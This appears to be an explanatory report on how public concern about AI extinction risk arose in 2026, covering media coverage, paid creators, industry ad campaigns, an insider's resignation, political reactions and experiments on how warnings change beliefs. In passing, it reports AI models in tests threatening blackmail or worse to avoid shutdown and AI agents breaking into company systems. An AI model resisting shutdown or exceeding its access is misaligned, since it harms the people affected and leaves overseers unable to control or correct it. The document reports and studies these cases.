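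The study came out in 2026, but the articles it examined date from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Newspapers may have been cautious because AI still seemed weak. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo*. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, all three newspapers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães thinks the newspapers served the technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and gave too little space to people who would resist it.

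None of these studies extends to the summer of 2026. They also count articles rather than readers, and one front-page story about a break-in may frighten more people than fifty reports on the inside pages.

### People who build the systems

Warnings from inside the industry attract attention because the speakers know the technology and seem to be arguing against their own interests. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely, and has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Elon Musk has given estimates as high as 20 per cent, and that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Amodei's phrase could cover outcomes well short of extinction, so his figure isn't directly comparable with the others.

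In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

It is hard to establish from outside why people in AI companies issue these warnings. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) mentions the familiar suspicion that the companies talk up danger for profit, but its journalists had spent months talking to dozens of people inside the companies and found them increasingly frightened. These people could still be wrong, and the article concedes that such vague warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise".

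### Campaign groups and the creators they pay

For about a decade, wealthy technology donors who worried about extinction spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elites. They funded nonprofits and gave grants, and many of the people they supported went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and government. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how some groups have since turned to the public, often by paying people who already have an audience.

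ControlAI has reached far more people by paying YouTube creators than through its own channel. The channel's videos drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and a sponsored episode of the popular science show *SciShow* drew 1.8 million. Miotti speaks of a "massive awareness gap with the public", and paying creators is an obvious way for a group with few followers to close it.

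The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects since 2025 and plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form. In Berkeley, California, the eight-week Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators, including former climate activists and someone who had made videos about novels. Fellows had to devote 60 per cent of their output during those weeks to AI's effects on society, which could include videos about jobs. Janet Oganah, a fellow who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, mostly covers work. Her audience is about 70 per cent women and might not otherwise hear from AI safety campaigners.

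Creators who are paid to spread these warnings don't always agree with them. Hank Green, who made the sponsored *SciShow* episode, says he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the opposing view seriously.

Competition for viewers affects how creators tell the story. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. To attract more viewers, he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video got 10 million views. The detail was real, but many people who saw only the title would have come away with a cruder idea of the experiment. Spartz has since turned to stories about how AI might take over the world, because he thinks stories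 evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

Some channels depend much less on sponsors. The host of Doom Debates, a show about extinction from AI, says in *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk* that viewers have given the show more than $250,000, nearly all of its funding. 80,000 Hours runs its own channel, and its video *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* has passed 10 million views. But a view can last a few seconds or an hour, so Manifund's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* proposes judging such channels by the minutes people watch for each dollar spent, adjusted for quality.

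Critics can point to the donors' other investments. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, are among the movement's most influential funders and were early investors in Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, denies that campaigners raise the alarm to help the companies. But he thinks many campaigners are "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose remedies that would hurt them.

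### Paid messages from the pro-AI side

Supporters of rapid AI development have their own campaign. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its backers include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The super PAC's nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, planned a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

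In April 2026 a marketing agency offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 a video to talk about AI and China, using a brief from Build American AI. *WIRED* first reported the offer, and *The Influence Machine* reports that the agency wanted women with left-leaning audiences. Sample scripts warned of China taking American jobs. An earlier round had asked for cheerful posts about American AI in everyday life. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* says that some of these were labelled as ads but did not always make clear who was paying. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a statement by a group that campaigns against large technology companies, called the whole campaign deceptive.

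Build American AI has also claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements to recruit them, or about a dollar a name. The advertisements asked people to help America "beat China". Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival group Public First Action, dismissed the list as "vaporware". Public First Action says it is fighting "Big Tech", although its only disclosed donor is Anthropic.

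The known scripts present China winning as the thing to fear, without trying to rebut the takeover scenario. A viewer could accept that message, still believe that nobody can control superintelligence, and therefore want America to build it first. Campaigners for a ban worry that alarm might lead to this reaction.

### What people see on YouTube and TikTok

Paid videos are a small part of what people watch about AI. Free Systems' *Memes > Doom*, by the political scientist Andy Hall, analyzes about 25,000 videos posted on YouTube and TikTok in 2026, with more than 2 billion total views. The team searched for keywords linked to positive or negative feelings about AI, transcribed the videos with software, used two language models to sort them, and checked samples by hand. Videos that embraced AI outnumbered those that opposed it by about three to one.

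Weighted by views, existential risk accounted for 8 per cent of the opposing group. Complaints that AI steals from artists had the largest share, at 22 per cent, followed by deepfakes and misinformation at 19 per cent. Data centres accounted for 6 per cent. If the three-to-one ratio also holds for views, existential risk accounted for roughly 2 per cent of the total, or about 40 million views.

One reader criticised the method, pointing out that Hall's team had classified what creators said rather than how audiences reacted. A video with 2 million views and a comment section full of insults would still count as embracing AI. Platforms also push AI videos at people who never asked for them. Another reader objected to counting memes as approval, since a clip of dancing pandas shows that somebody used AI to make it but is little evidence of what anyone thinks of AI.

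The objections are good, but they weaken the three-to-one ratio more than the finding about existential risk. Memes and visual effects made up 43 per cent of the content that embraced AI. Without them, the ratio would fall to about 1.7 to one, and the share for existential risk would rise only from 2 to 3 per cent. The choice of keywords could matter more, because a search built around approval and disapproval may miss a calm documentary about superintelligence. Hall also describes no videos about the summer's break-ins, so the study probably predates them.

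Many of the most popular doom videos just showed Hinton or another well-known figure giving an opinion. The creators were passing on insiders' warnings, and they sometimes added images from films. One TikTok video about an Anthropic model used images of Ultron, the robot villain of a Marvel film.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work might wipe out humanity before 2030, that neither company was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives".

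Three Anthropic researchers publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, said Coxon was correct. Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising AI systems more capable than people, wrote that it could happen in the next few years and that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

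Coxon was more measured when he spoke to a reporter. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising its value. Accusing a company of gambling with people's lives also seems unlikely to raise its share price. These points weaken the suspicion of marketing but don't remove it entirely, because he still held equity in OpenAI.

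The post had 110 million views by the next day and more than 150 million by 10 September, according to Fortune (2026). Earlier resignation posts drew far fewer views. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, wrote that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people, but X counts views, and one person can add several by scrolling past a post more than once. A view also doesn't show that anyone read the post.

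Even so, this warning spread at least 100 times as far as Sharma's. Lichtenberg suggests that data centres had made the public readier to listen. Polls showed opinion turning against them in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned, and by September more than 70 per cent of Americans opposed having one nearby. Amrith Ramkumar, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who covered the resignation, gave different reasons on PBS News Hour: the severity of the claim, the recent cases of AI systems hacking companies, and the fact that Coxon's colleagues agreed with him rather than distancing themselves.

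Luck may also have played a part. Lichtenberg cites the availability cascade, an idea from the economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so they repeat it more. A post that a few large accounts happen to share early can start a cascade while an equally good post does not. Cascades can spread true claims as well as false ones, so the number of views isn't evidence of whether Coxon is right. All these explanations fit the facts, and one episode isn't enough to determine how much each contributed.

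### How politicians responded

Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, urged Congress to pass a bipartisan "AI Kill Switch" bill, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, called for a special session on AI, according to Sumsub (2026), an identity-verification company that also publishes news. Representative Ro Khanna posted a five-step plan that included a new federal agency. A former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

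Much of this was under way before Coxon wrote anything. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported the senator's proposed ban on 3 September, five days before Coxon's warning. Common Dreams reported that Representative Greg Casar and 18 other House Democrats had also already asked for the heads of AI companies to testify under oath about the hacking incidents. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) said that Coxon's warning had "jolted awake" some lawmakers, but that the bill with the best chance, from Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was already in preparation.

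Cruz described that bill as dealing with catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. Those are mainly dangers of misuse, whereas Coxon had warned about companies racing towards a superintelligence that improves itself. At least one senator had therefore linked the warning the public heard to a bill about a different danger. Congress was away from Washington at the time, so the first response was mostly statements and posts. Paul Williams, who runs a policy nonprofit, complained in Common Dreams that the Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months.

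### Whether the concern is manufactured

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. In the AI Inside podcast episode *Follow the Funding of AI Doom*, the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues in more detail that groups with hundreds of millions of dollars in funding spread fear through questionable surveys and influence over the media. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, also accuses a documentary about AI of treating Eliezer Yudkowsky as the equal of Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist.

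The money influences which stories people see, but the direct audience looks too small to account for polls such as Quinnipiac's, in which 73 per cent said they were concerned about human survival. Even if every view of ControlAI's paid collaboration, the *SciShow* episode, the 80,000 Hours video and Spartz's "murder" video came from a different American adult, they would have reached about 23 million people, or less than 9 per cent of the country's roughly 270 million adults. The true share must be lower, since many viewers live abroad or watched more than one of these videos.

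Campaigners may have more influence indirectly, by shaping what journalists, lawmakers and AI researchers say. A decade of spending aimed at elites may have helped produce researchers who take extinction seriously. The 2023 open letter asking for a pause was also a campaign, and concern in YouGov's polls up to mid-2025 peaked just after it. But concern then fell for a year and a half, which is hard to explain if funding alone could sustain it. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public still ranked existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI.

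No one can completely separate events from the people who report them. Nobody outside OpenAI and Hugging Face would have known about the break-in if the companies had kept quiet, and headline writers decided whether to say the agents had "gone rogue". But the break-ins did happen, and no campaign group is known to have paid for Coxon's post. Most likely, the public's reaction in September came mainly from real events and insiders' warnings, which reached people who already disliked AI companies for other reasons. This judgment rests on circumstantial evidence, and better data could overturn it.

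| Evidence | If campaigns produce the concern | If events produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Concern rises after paid videos and advertisements, even in months without incidents | Concern rises after a break-in, even when no campaign is running |
| Exposure | People who saw more campaign material become more worried than similar people who saw less | Both groups change by about the same amount once they hear the news |
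| People who saw no campaign material | Their concern barely changes | Their concern rises about as much as everyone else's |

Timing would be the easiest to check. A pollster who asked the same question every day could have compared changes in the answers with the dates of OpenAI's disclosure (21 July), Coxon's post (8 September) and the sponsored videos. However, campaigners publish more when AI is in the news, so the effects of news coverage and campaigns are often hard to separate. Quiet months would therefore be the most informative, because any rise after a large paid campaign would have few other explanations.

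To measure the effect of exposure to the warnings, researchers could ask a panel of volunteers to share their viewing histories and answer the same questions several times. A single survey couldn't show whether videos about doom make people worried, because worried people seek them out and platforms then recommend more. People who haven't been exposed are also hard to find, since someone who has never heard of ControlAI may have heard the warnings from a brother who watched *SciShow* or an MP who signed the statement.

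Campaign groups could avoid most of these problems by choosing at random where their advertisements run. If ControlAI advertised in half of a set of comparable towns and an independent pollster surveyed all of them before and after, the difference between the two halves would show how much the advertisements had increased concern. Build American AI could do the same to find out how much its advertisements reassure people.

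## What hearing a warning does to people's beliefs

Researchers have shown warnings to individual people and compared their answers either with those of people who read something else or with the answers they themselves gave an hour earlier. The most informative studies used newspaper headlines, a packet of articles and a public lecture, and in each one the warning immediately changed some beliefs. No campaign group is known to have tested its warnings by advertising in only half of a set of matched towns.

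### Five headlines and the distraction claim

Critics such as Bender and Hanna say that takeover stories distract people from the harm AI already does. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim as it applies to individuals. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

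Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with an article's opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not tone.

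Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The ratings covered capability (how likely AI was to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it), likelihood (the chance of it happening within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it happened). Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Whether these headlines distract people from immediate risks depends on how they changed the ratings of those risks.

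| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Effect of the existential headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1–5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1–10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1–10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1–10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

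A P-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually count anything below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would fall below that by luck alone, so they adjusted the P-values upwards.

Six of the seven estimates are positive, the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts, though only one is clearly distinguishable from chance. The seventh, a fall in perceived impact in the second experiment, just missed statistical significance. Such a fall would make psychological sense, because losing a job may seem less important to someone who has just read about the end of humanity, but it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Calculations from the published figures show that the third experiment's results are compatible with anything from a fall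 of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so any distraction among American readers was small. However, half the participants in the second experiment were British, and nobody has repeated the test in Britain alone.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that respondents were "much more worried" about present risks than about future catastrophes. The ratings support a narrower claim, that participants thought immediate harms were more likely and AI more capable of causing them. Participants rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally. None of these ratings measures worry, and people can worry most about a danger they think is unlikely.

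*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the study, concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the experiments did not measure attention in newsrooms or legislatures, where attention is more limited. Hoes was more careful in the university's statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present ones. She and Gilardi also had some participants rank the risks, which forces a choice, but their article reports only the ratings.

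Parliamentary records could be used to test whether hearing about extinction distracts lawmakers from AI problems such as bias, fraud and deepfakes. ControlAI knows when it briefed each British parliamentarian. A researcher could count the questions each one asked ministers about those problems before and after the briefing, and compare the change with that among colleagues still waiting for a briefing. If the warning does distract lawmakers, the briefed group's count should fall relative to the other group's.

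### Human-like wording and a packet of warnings

Hou and colleagues used longer texts and asked about a wider range of beliefs. Between January and May 2026, they recruited 900 people in the United States without a background in computer science and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Most read neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, which suggest films and products. Half of these readers got a version that described the technology in human terms.

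The researchers looked for two kinds of language that make AI seem human. One is the use of verbs that people associate with human activity, as when a writer says AI "crafts" content but could have used "produce". The other is wording that presents AI as the one who acts rather than as a tool that people use. One version of an article said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

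When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes. These included beliefs about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of AI, and whether safety testing works. The result on loss of control was inconclusive for language models alone, which are the subject of most current warnings.

A separate group of 97 people read real, unedited warnings. The packet contained parts of an academic overview of catastrophic AI risks, a *New York Times* article on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which a Claude model threatened to expose an executive's affair. Hou and colleagues included this group to check that one reading session could change anybody's mind. Afterwards, readers took a less favourable view of AI's impact on society and had less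 confidence in safety testing.

Hou and colleagues use Bayes factors to describe how strong this evidence is. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. Suppose a friend has either an ordinary coin or one with heads on both sides, and throws five heads in a row. The two-headed coin was certain to produce that result, while an ordinary coin produces it one time in 32, so the Bayes factor in favour of the two-headed coin is 32. A factor near 1 means that both hypotheses predicted the data about equally well, so the data favour neither. If the data fit "no effect" better, researchers can invert the ratio to show how strongly the data support it. An ordinary significance test can't do this, because a high P-value may mean either that there is no effect or that there were too few participants to find one.

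A Bayes factor of 32 multiplies the odds a person already gave that the coin is a trick by 32. Someone who began by thinking it 1,000 to 1 against should still think it about 31 to 1 against after seeing the five heads. A small effect can also produce a large Bayes factor, because the evidence for it is very clear if nearly everyone shows it.

| Belief | Result after the packet of warnings | Bayes factor |
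|---|---|---|
| AI's overall impact on society | Less favourable | 147,324 for a change |
| How well safety testing works | Less confidence | 37 for a change |
| How much blame developers deserve for harm | Little or no change | 3.3 for no change |
| Whether people will lose control of AI | Inconclusive | – |

The way the researchers asked about loss of control may explain why people's answers didn't clearly change after they read about AI seeking power and resisting its makers. To avoid repetition, the researchers used different statements before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order. If people found the later statements harder to accept, a real rise in fear might not have shown up in the figures. The result on safety testing has the same weakness, because harder questions afterwards could have made people seem less confident than they had become. The result on AI's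 overall impact is both the strongest and the most trustworthy, because that question was the same both times. Readers of the neutral articles answered the same sets of questions, so comparing their changes with those of the 97 would largely solve the problem.

People who read the warnings did not clearly blame developers less for everyday harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours. This bears on Khlaaf's worry that stories about rogue machines let companies escape blame. The evidence is only moderate, and people might assign blame differently after a break-in.

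Hou and colleagues also had participants describe a picture of someone talking to a chatbot. After the packet of warnings, people described the chatbot in more human terms. The researchers call this strong evidence, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.67, which is weak by the usual standards. If the effect is real, warnings may encourage people to see AI the way Ruth, the imagined nurse, already does, as something that thinks and resents like a person.

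### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at a book event at Harvard University. He talked for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took questions from the audience. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The two then wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a paper on how the audience's opinions had changed.

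About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies proceed "largely unimpeded". Respondents chose one of seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints. The mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one, and 54 chose the same one both times.

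| How much people said they already knew | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among self-described experts comes from two people, who each moved down by about 20 points. That is too few to show that experts find Soares unconvincing. The larger change among newcomers is based on more people, but Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event. Someone who had just heard several surprising arguments may have decided that they had known only "a little" beforehand, which would make newcomers look easier to persuade than they were.

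The audience had also chosen to be there, so the event can't show what people in general believe. Before Soares spoke, the audience's average estimate was 50.5 per cent. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave an average of 16.2 per cent and a median of 5 per cent to a similar question that didn't assume companies would proceed unimpeded. About 93 per cent of the audience already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

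It is also a poor guide to how much a typical person would change their mind. People who spend an evening on a book with that title may be unusually open to its argument, but those who already think disaster likely have less room to raise their estimates. Nobody knows which effect was stronger. The comparison also leaves out forty people who answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took that survey was 4.4 points, not 6.4.

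The lack of a control group matters less than it would in a study lasting months, since outside news is unlikely to have changed many minds in an hour. But people who answer the same question twice can guess what the researchers hope to see, and some may move towards the speaker's view out of politeness, even in an anonymous poll. The organisers could have avoided the effect of repetition by randomly assigning half the audience to answer only before the talk and the other half only after it. To reduce the effect of politeness, they could ask again a month later, when Soares is not present.

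Soares helped produce the result and had an interest in it, because he leads MIRI, which wants superintelligence banned. There is no sign that he and Kestin misreported anything, and they list many of these weaknesses themselves. Their interpretation is more open to question. Confidence rose along with the estimates, most of all among newcomers, and Soares and Kestin take this as a sign that people had gained clarity. But an hour with a persuasive speaker could also make people more confident, and a newcomer who had understood both sides of a question that divides experts might reasonably have left less certain.

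Kestin and Soares also report that the answers were 3,734 times as likely under their best-fitting hypothesis as under the hypothesis that people who changed were equally likely to go up or down. They picked the best-fitting hypothesis after seeing the answers, so this ratio is not a Bayes factor. Giving equal weight in advance to every possible probability of going up produces a Bayes factor of about 590. Either number is good evidence that more people moved up than down, but doesn't help to explain why.

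Before the talk, estimates did not differ significantly with prior knowledge. Afterwards, people who had known less gave higher estimates than people who had known more, which counts against the idea that newcomers simply caught up with better-informed people. Newcomers may have heard the most persuasive case for danger without yet knowing the best replies, although Kestin had raised several of them.

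### Which arguments and messengers persuade

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 short warnings about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

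Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. The paper cites online searches for "AI regulation" as a sign of what does get the public's attention, noting that they stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press was reporting suicides linked to chatbots.

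The message test measured only which messages people prefer and did not examine any of these explanations. One of the six themes has to finish last, even if all of them are persuasive. Hoes and Gilardi's participants raised their ratings after reading existential headlines, so people don't simply shut such messages out. They may accept that extinction is possible and still think a message about their job gives them a better reason to sign something. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, and he and his co-authors openly favour campaigning on everyday harms.

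A British trial came closer to measuring action. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Extinction again came last, scoring 14 on an index where environmental harm scored 100. The index compares the harms with one another, so this doesn't mean that 14 per cent of readers were willing to act. Jobs, the theme that did best in America, scored only 58. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Social Change Lab set out to help campaigners, and its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a "mobilization gap" between concern about AI and taking part in a movement.

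The way a story is told also affects how much concern it raises. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Concern rose after every story, but it rose more when the story had an identifiable victim than when it gave statistics. The researchers' analysis suggests that vividness explains the difference. One person's misfortune is no better evidence of a widespread danger than a figure covering many people, so at least part of the extra concern probably didn't come from learning how big the danger is.

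Who delivers a warning may matter most to people who distrust the technology industry. In late July 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals used dials to record their reactions as they listened to a script. The script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found these fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed real to them.

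A documented event may well persuade people who dismiss a chief executive's prediction, but the effect of the break-in can't be isolated, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script and nobody heard the old version in August. The August script admitted, for example, that the danger sounded like Hollywood. Participants also responded by naming films, including *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. The mention of Hollywood may have prompted them, but their responses show how easily people fit a real incident into a story they already know.

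AI experts are harder to persuade with a short text. The passages Field gave them barely changed their opinions, although they generally liked what they read, especially an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment.

### How long the change lasts

Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares all measured beliefs in the same session as the warning, so their studies cannot rule out that any change faded within days. A change that brief would matter little to a regulator. The best evidence on duration comes from research on other topics.

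*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) reports that 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which answered their particular reasons with evidence. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months. *Durable attitude change using active processing* also tested conversations with AI and followed people for longer. Most attitude changes were still present after a week. By seven weeks only story-based arguments still had an effect, though some overall change remained at 18 weeks.

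In that second study, people who vividly remembered the conversation had changed their attitudes more, but how accurately they remembered the argument made no difference. If warnings about AI work the same way, many people will stay worried after forgetting why. Some people who tell pollsters they are concerned but give a muddled explanation may have heard a good explanation in the past.

These results may not carry over to warnings. A conversation that deals with someone's own doubts takes more effort than reading five headlines, so its effects could last longer. The Harvard audience could question Soares, so its experience was somewhere in between. Talking a person out of a false belief is also different from giving them a new fear. In YouGov's polls, concern about the end of the human race fell for a year and a half after the open letter of 2023, a hint that fear of AI fades. But YouGov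 questioned different people each time, so its figures can't show whether the same individuals calmed down.

Repetition may matter as much as the strength of any one message. The experiments exposed people to a warning only once, whereas someone following the news in September 2026 could have seen the warning every day for weeks.

### A study that would separate learning from fright

A warning informs people if they understand the scenario better afterwards and if stronger evidence makes them think it more likely. It only frightens them if they become more worried however weak the evidence is. Most existing studies don't show which of these happened, because they record increases in concern or risk estimates without varying the strength of the evidence or testing what people learned.

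A better experiment would vary the evidence and the vividness separately. Some participants would read about a thought experiment, such as the superintelligence that gives everyone tumours in order to cure cancer. Others would read about the Hugging Face break-in and learn that people regained control and that some of the usual safeguards were off. Each text would come in a plain version and a vivid one, and a control group would read about something unrelated. Everything in the texts would be true or clearly labelled as imaginary, so the researchers wouldn't have to deceive anyone.

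Researchers could also vary the messenger by having an AI company employee and an independent critic both endorse the texts, then telling each reader about only one endorser.

The study would interview participants before the reading, immediately afterwards and three months later. Each time, they would take a true-or-false test of what the scenario involves, estimate its probability as a number, and say how worried they were. They would also divide a fixed budget between takeover and present harms, which would be a stricter test of the distraction claim than separate ratings. About 1,000 people in each group at the final interview would be enough to detect most differences of four percentage points in the average estimate, assuming that individual answers typically differ from the average by about 30 points.

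At the three-month interview, the researchers would tell half the participants some true good news, such as that a safeguard has since stopped agents from escaping in tests. People who had learned from the warning should lower their estimates of the risk at least a little. If their worry stayed the same, and vivid texts about a thought experiment had raised it as much as vivid texts about a real break-in, officials would have good reason to wait a few months before treating a surge of alarm as a considered opinion. If the break-in had moved people much more than the thought experiment, and their test scores had also improved, the alarm would deserve a quicker response.

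## Whether worried consumers use AI differently

A warning can change what people believe about AI without changing how they use it. In the United States, use and worry have both risen. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49 per cent of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 per cent in 2024, though the question's wording changed in between. According to Pew Research Center, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 37 per cent in 2021.

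These trends don't show that worry affects AI use or that AI use affects worry. AI use might have grown even faster if people had worried less, or using AI may have given them more to worry about.

### Who uses AI and who worries

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, found that 39 per cent of respondents said AI does more harm than good. That was up from 31 per cent in 2025 but close to the 40 per cent recorded in 2023. Among adults under 30, however, the share reached 47 per cent, up from 36 per cent a year earlier and 27 per cent in 2024.

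Younger adults also use AI more. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57 per cent of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28 per cent of older adults. But the young people who use AI most may not be the ones who worry most. Comparisons between countries and income groups have the same weakness. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes Gallup's finding that wealthy countries with many daily users tend to be more fearful. Morning Consult's *Gauging Global Consumers' Fear About Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that higher-income Americans are more likely both to see AI as a threat and to use it heavily.

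Many people must both use AI and worry about it. In May 2026, 65 per cent of American adults said they had used a large language model in the past week, according to *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026). In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 per cent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. If both figures are right, at least 38 per cent of adults are in both groups, because the shares add up to 138 per cent. With Pew's lower figure for use, the minimum is 22 per cent, or about 60 million people.

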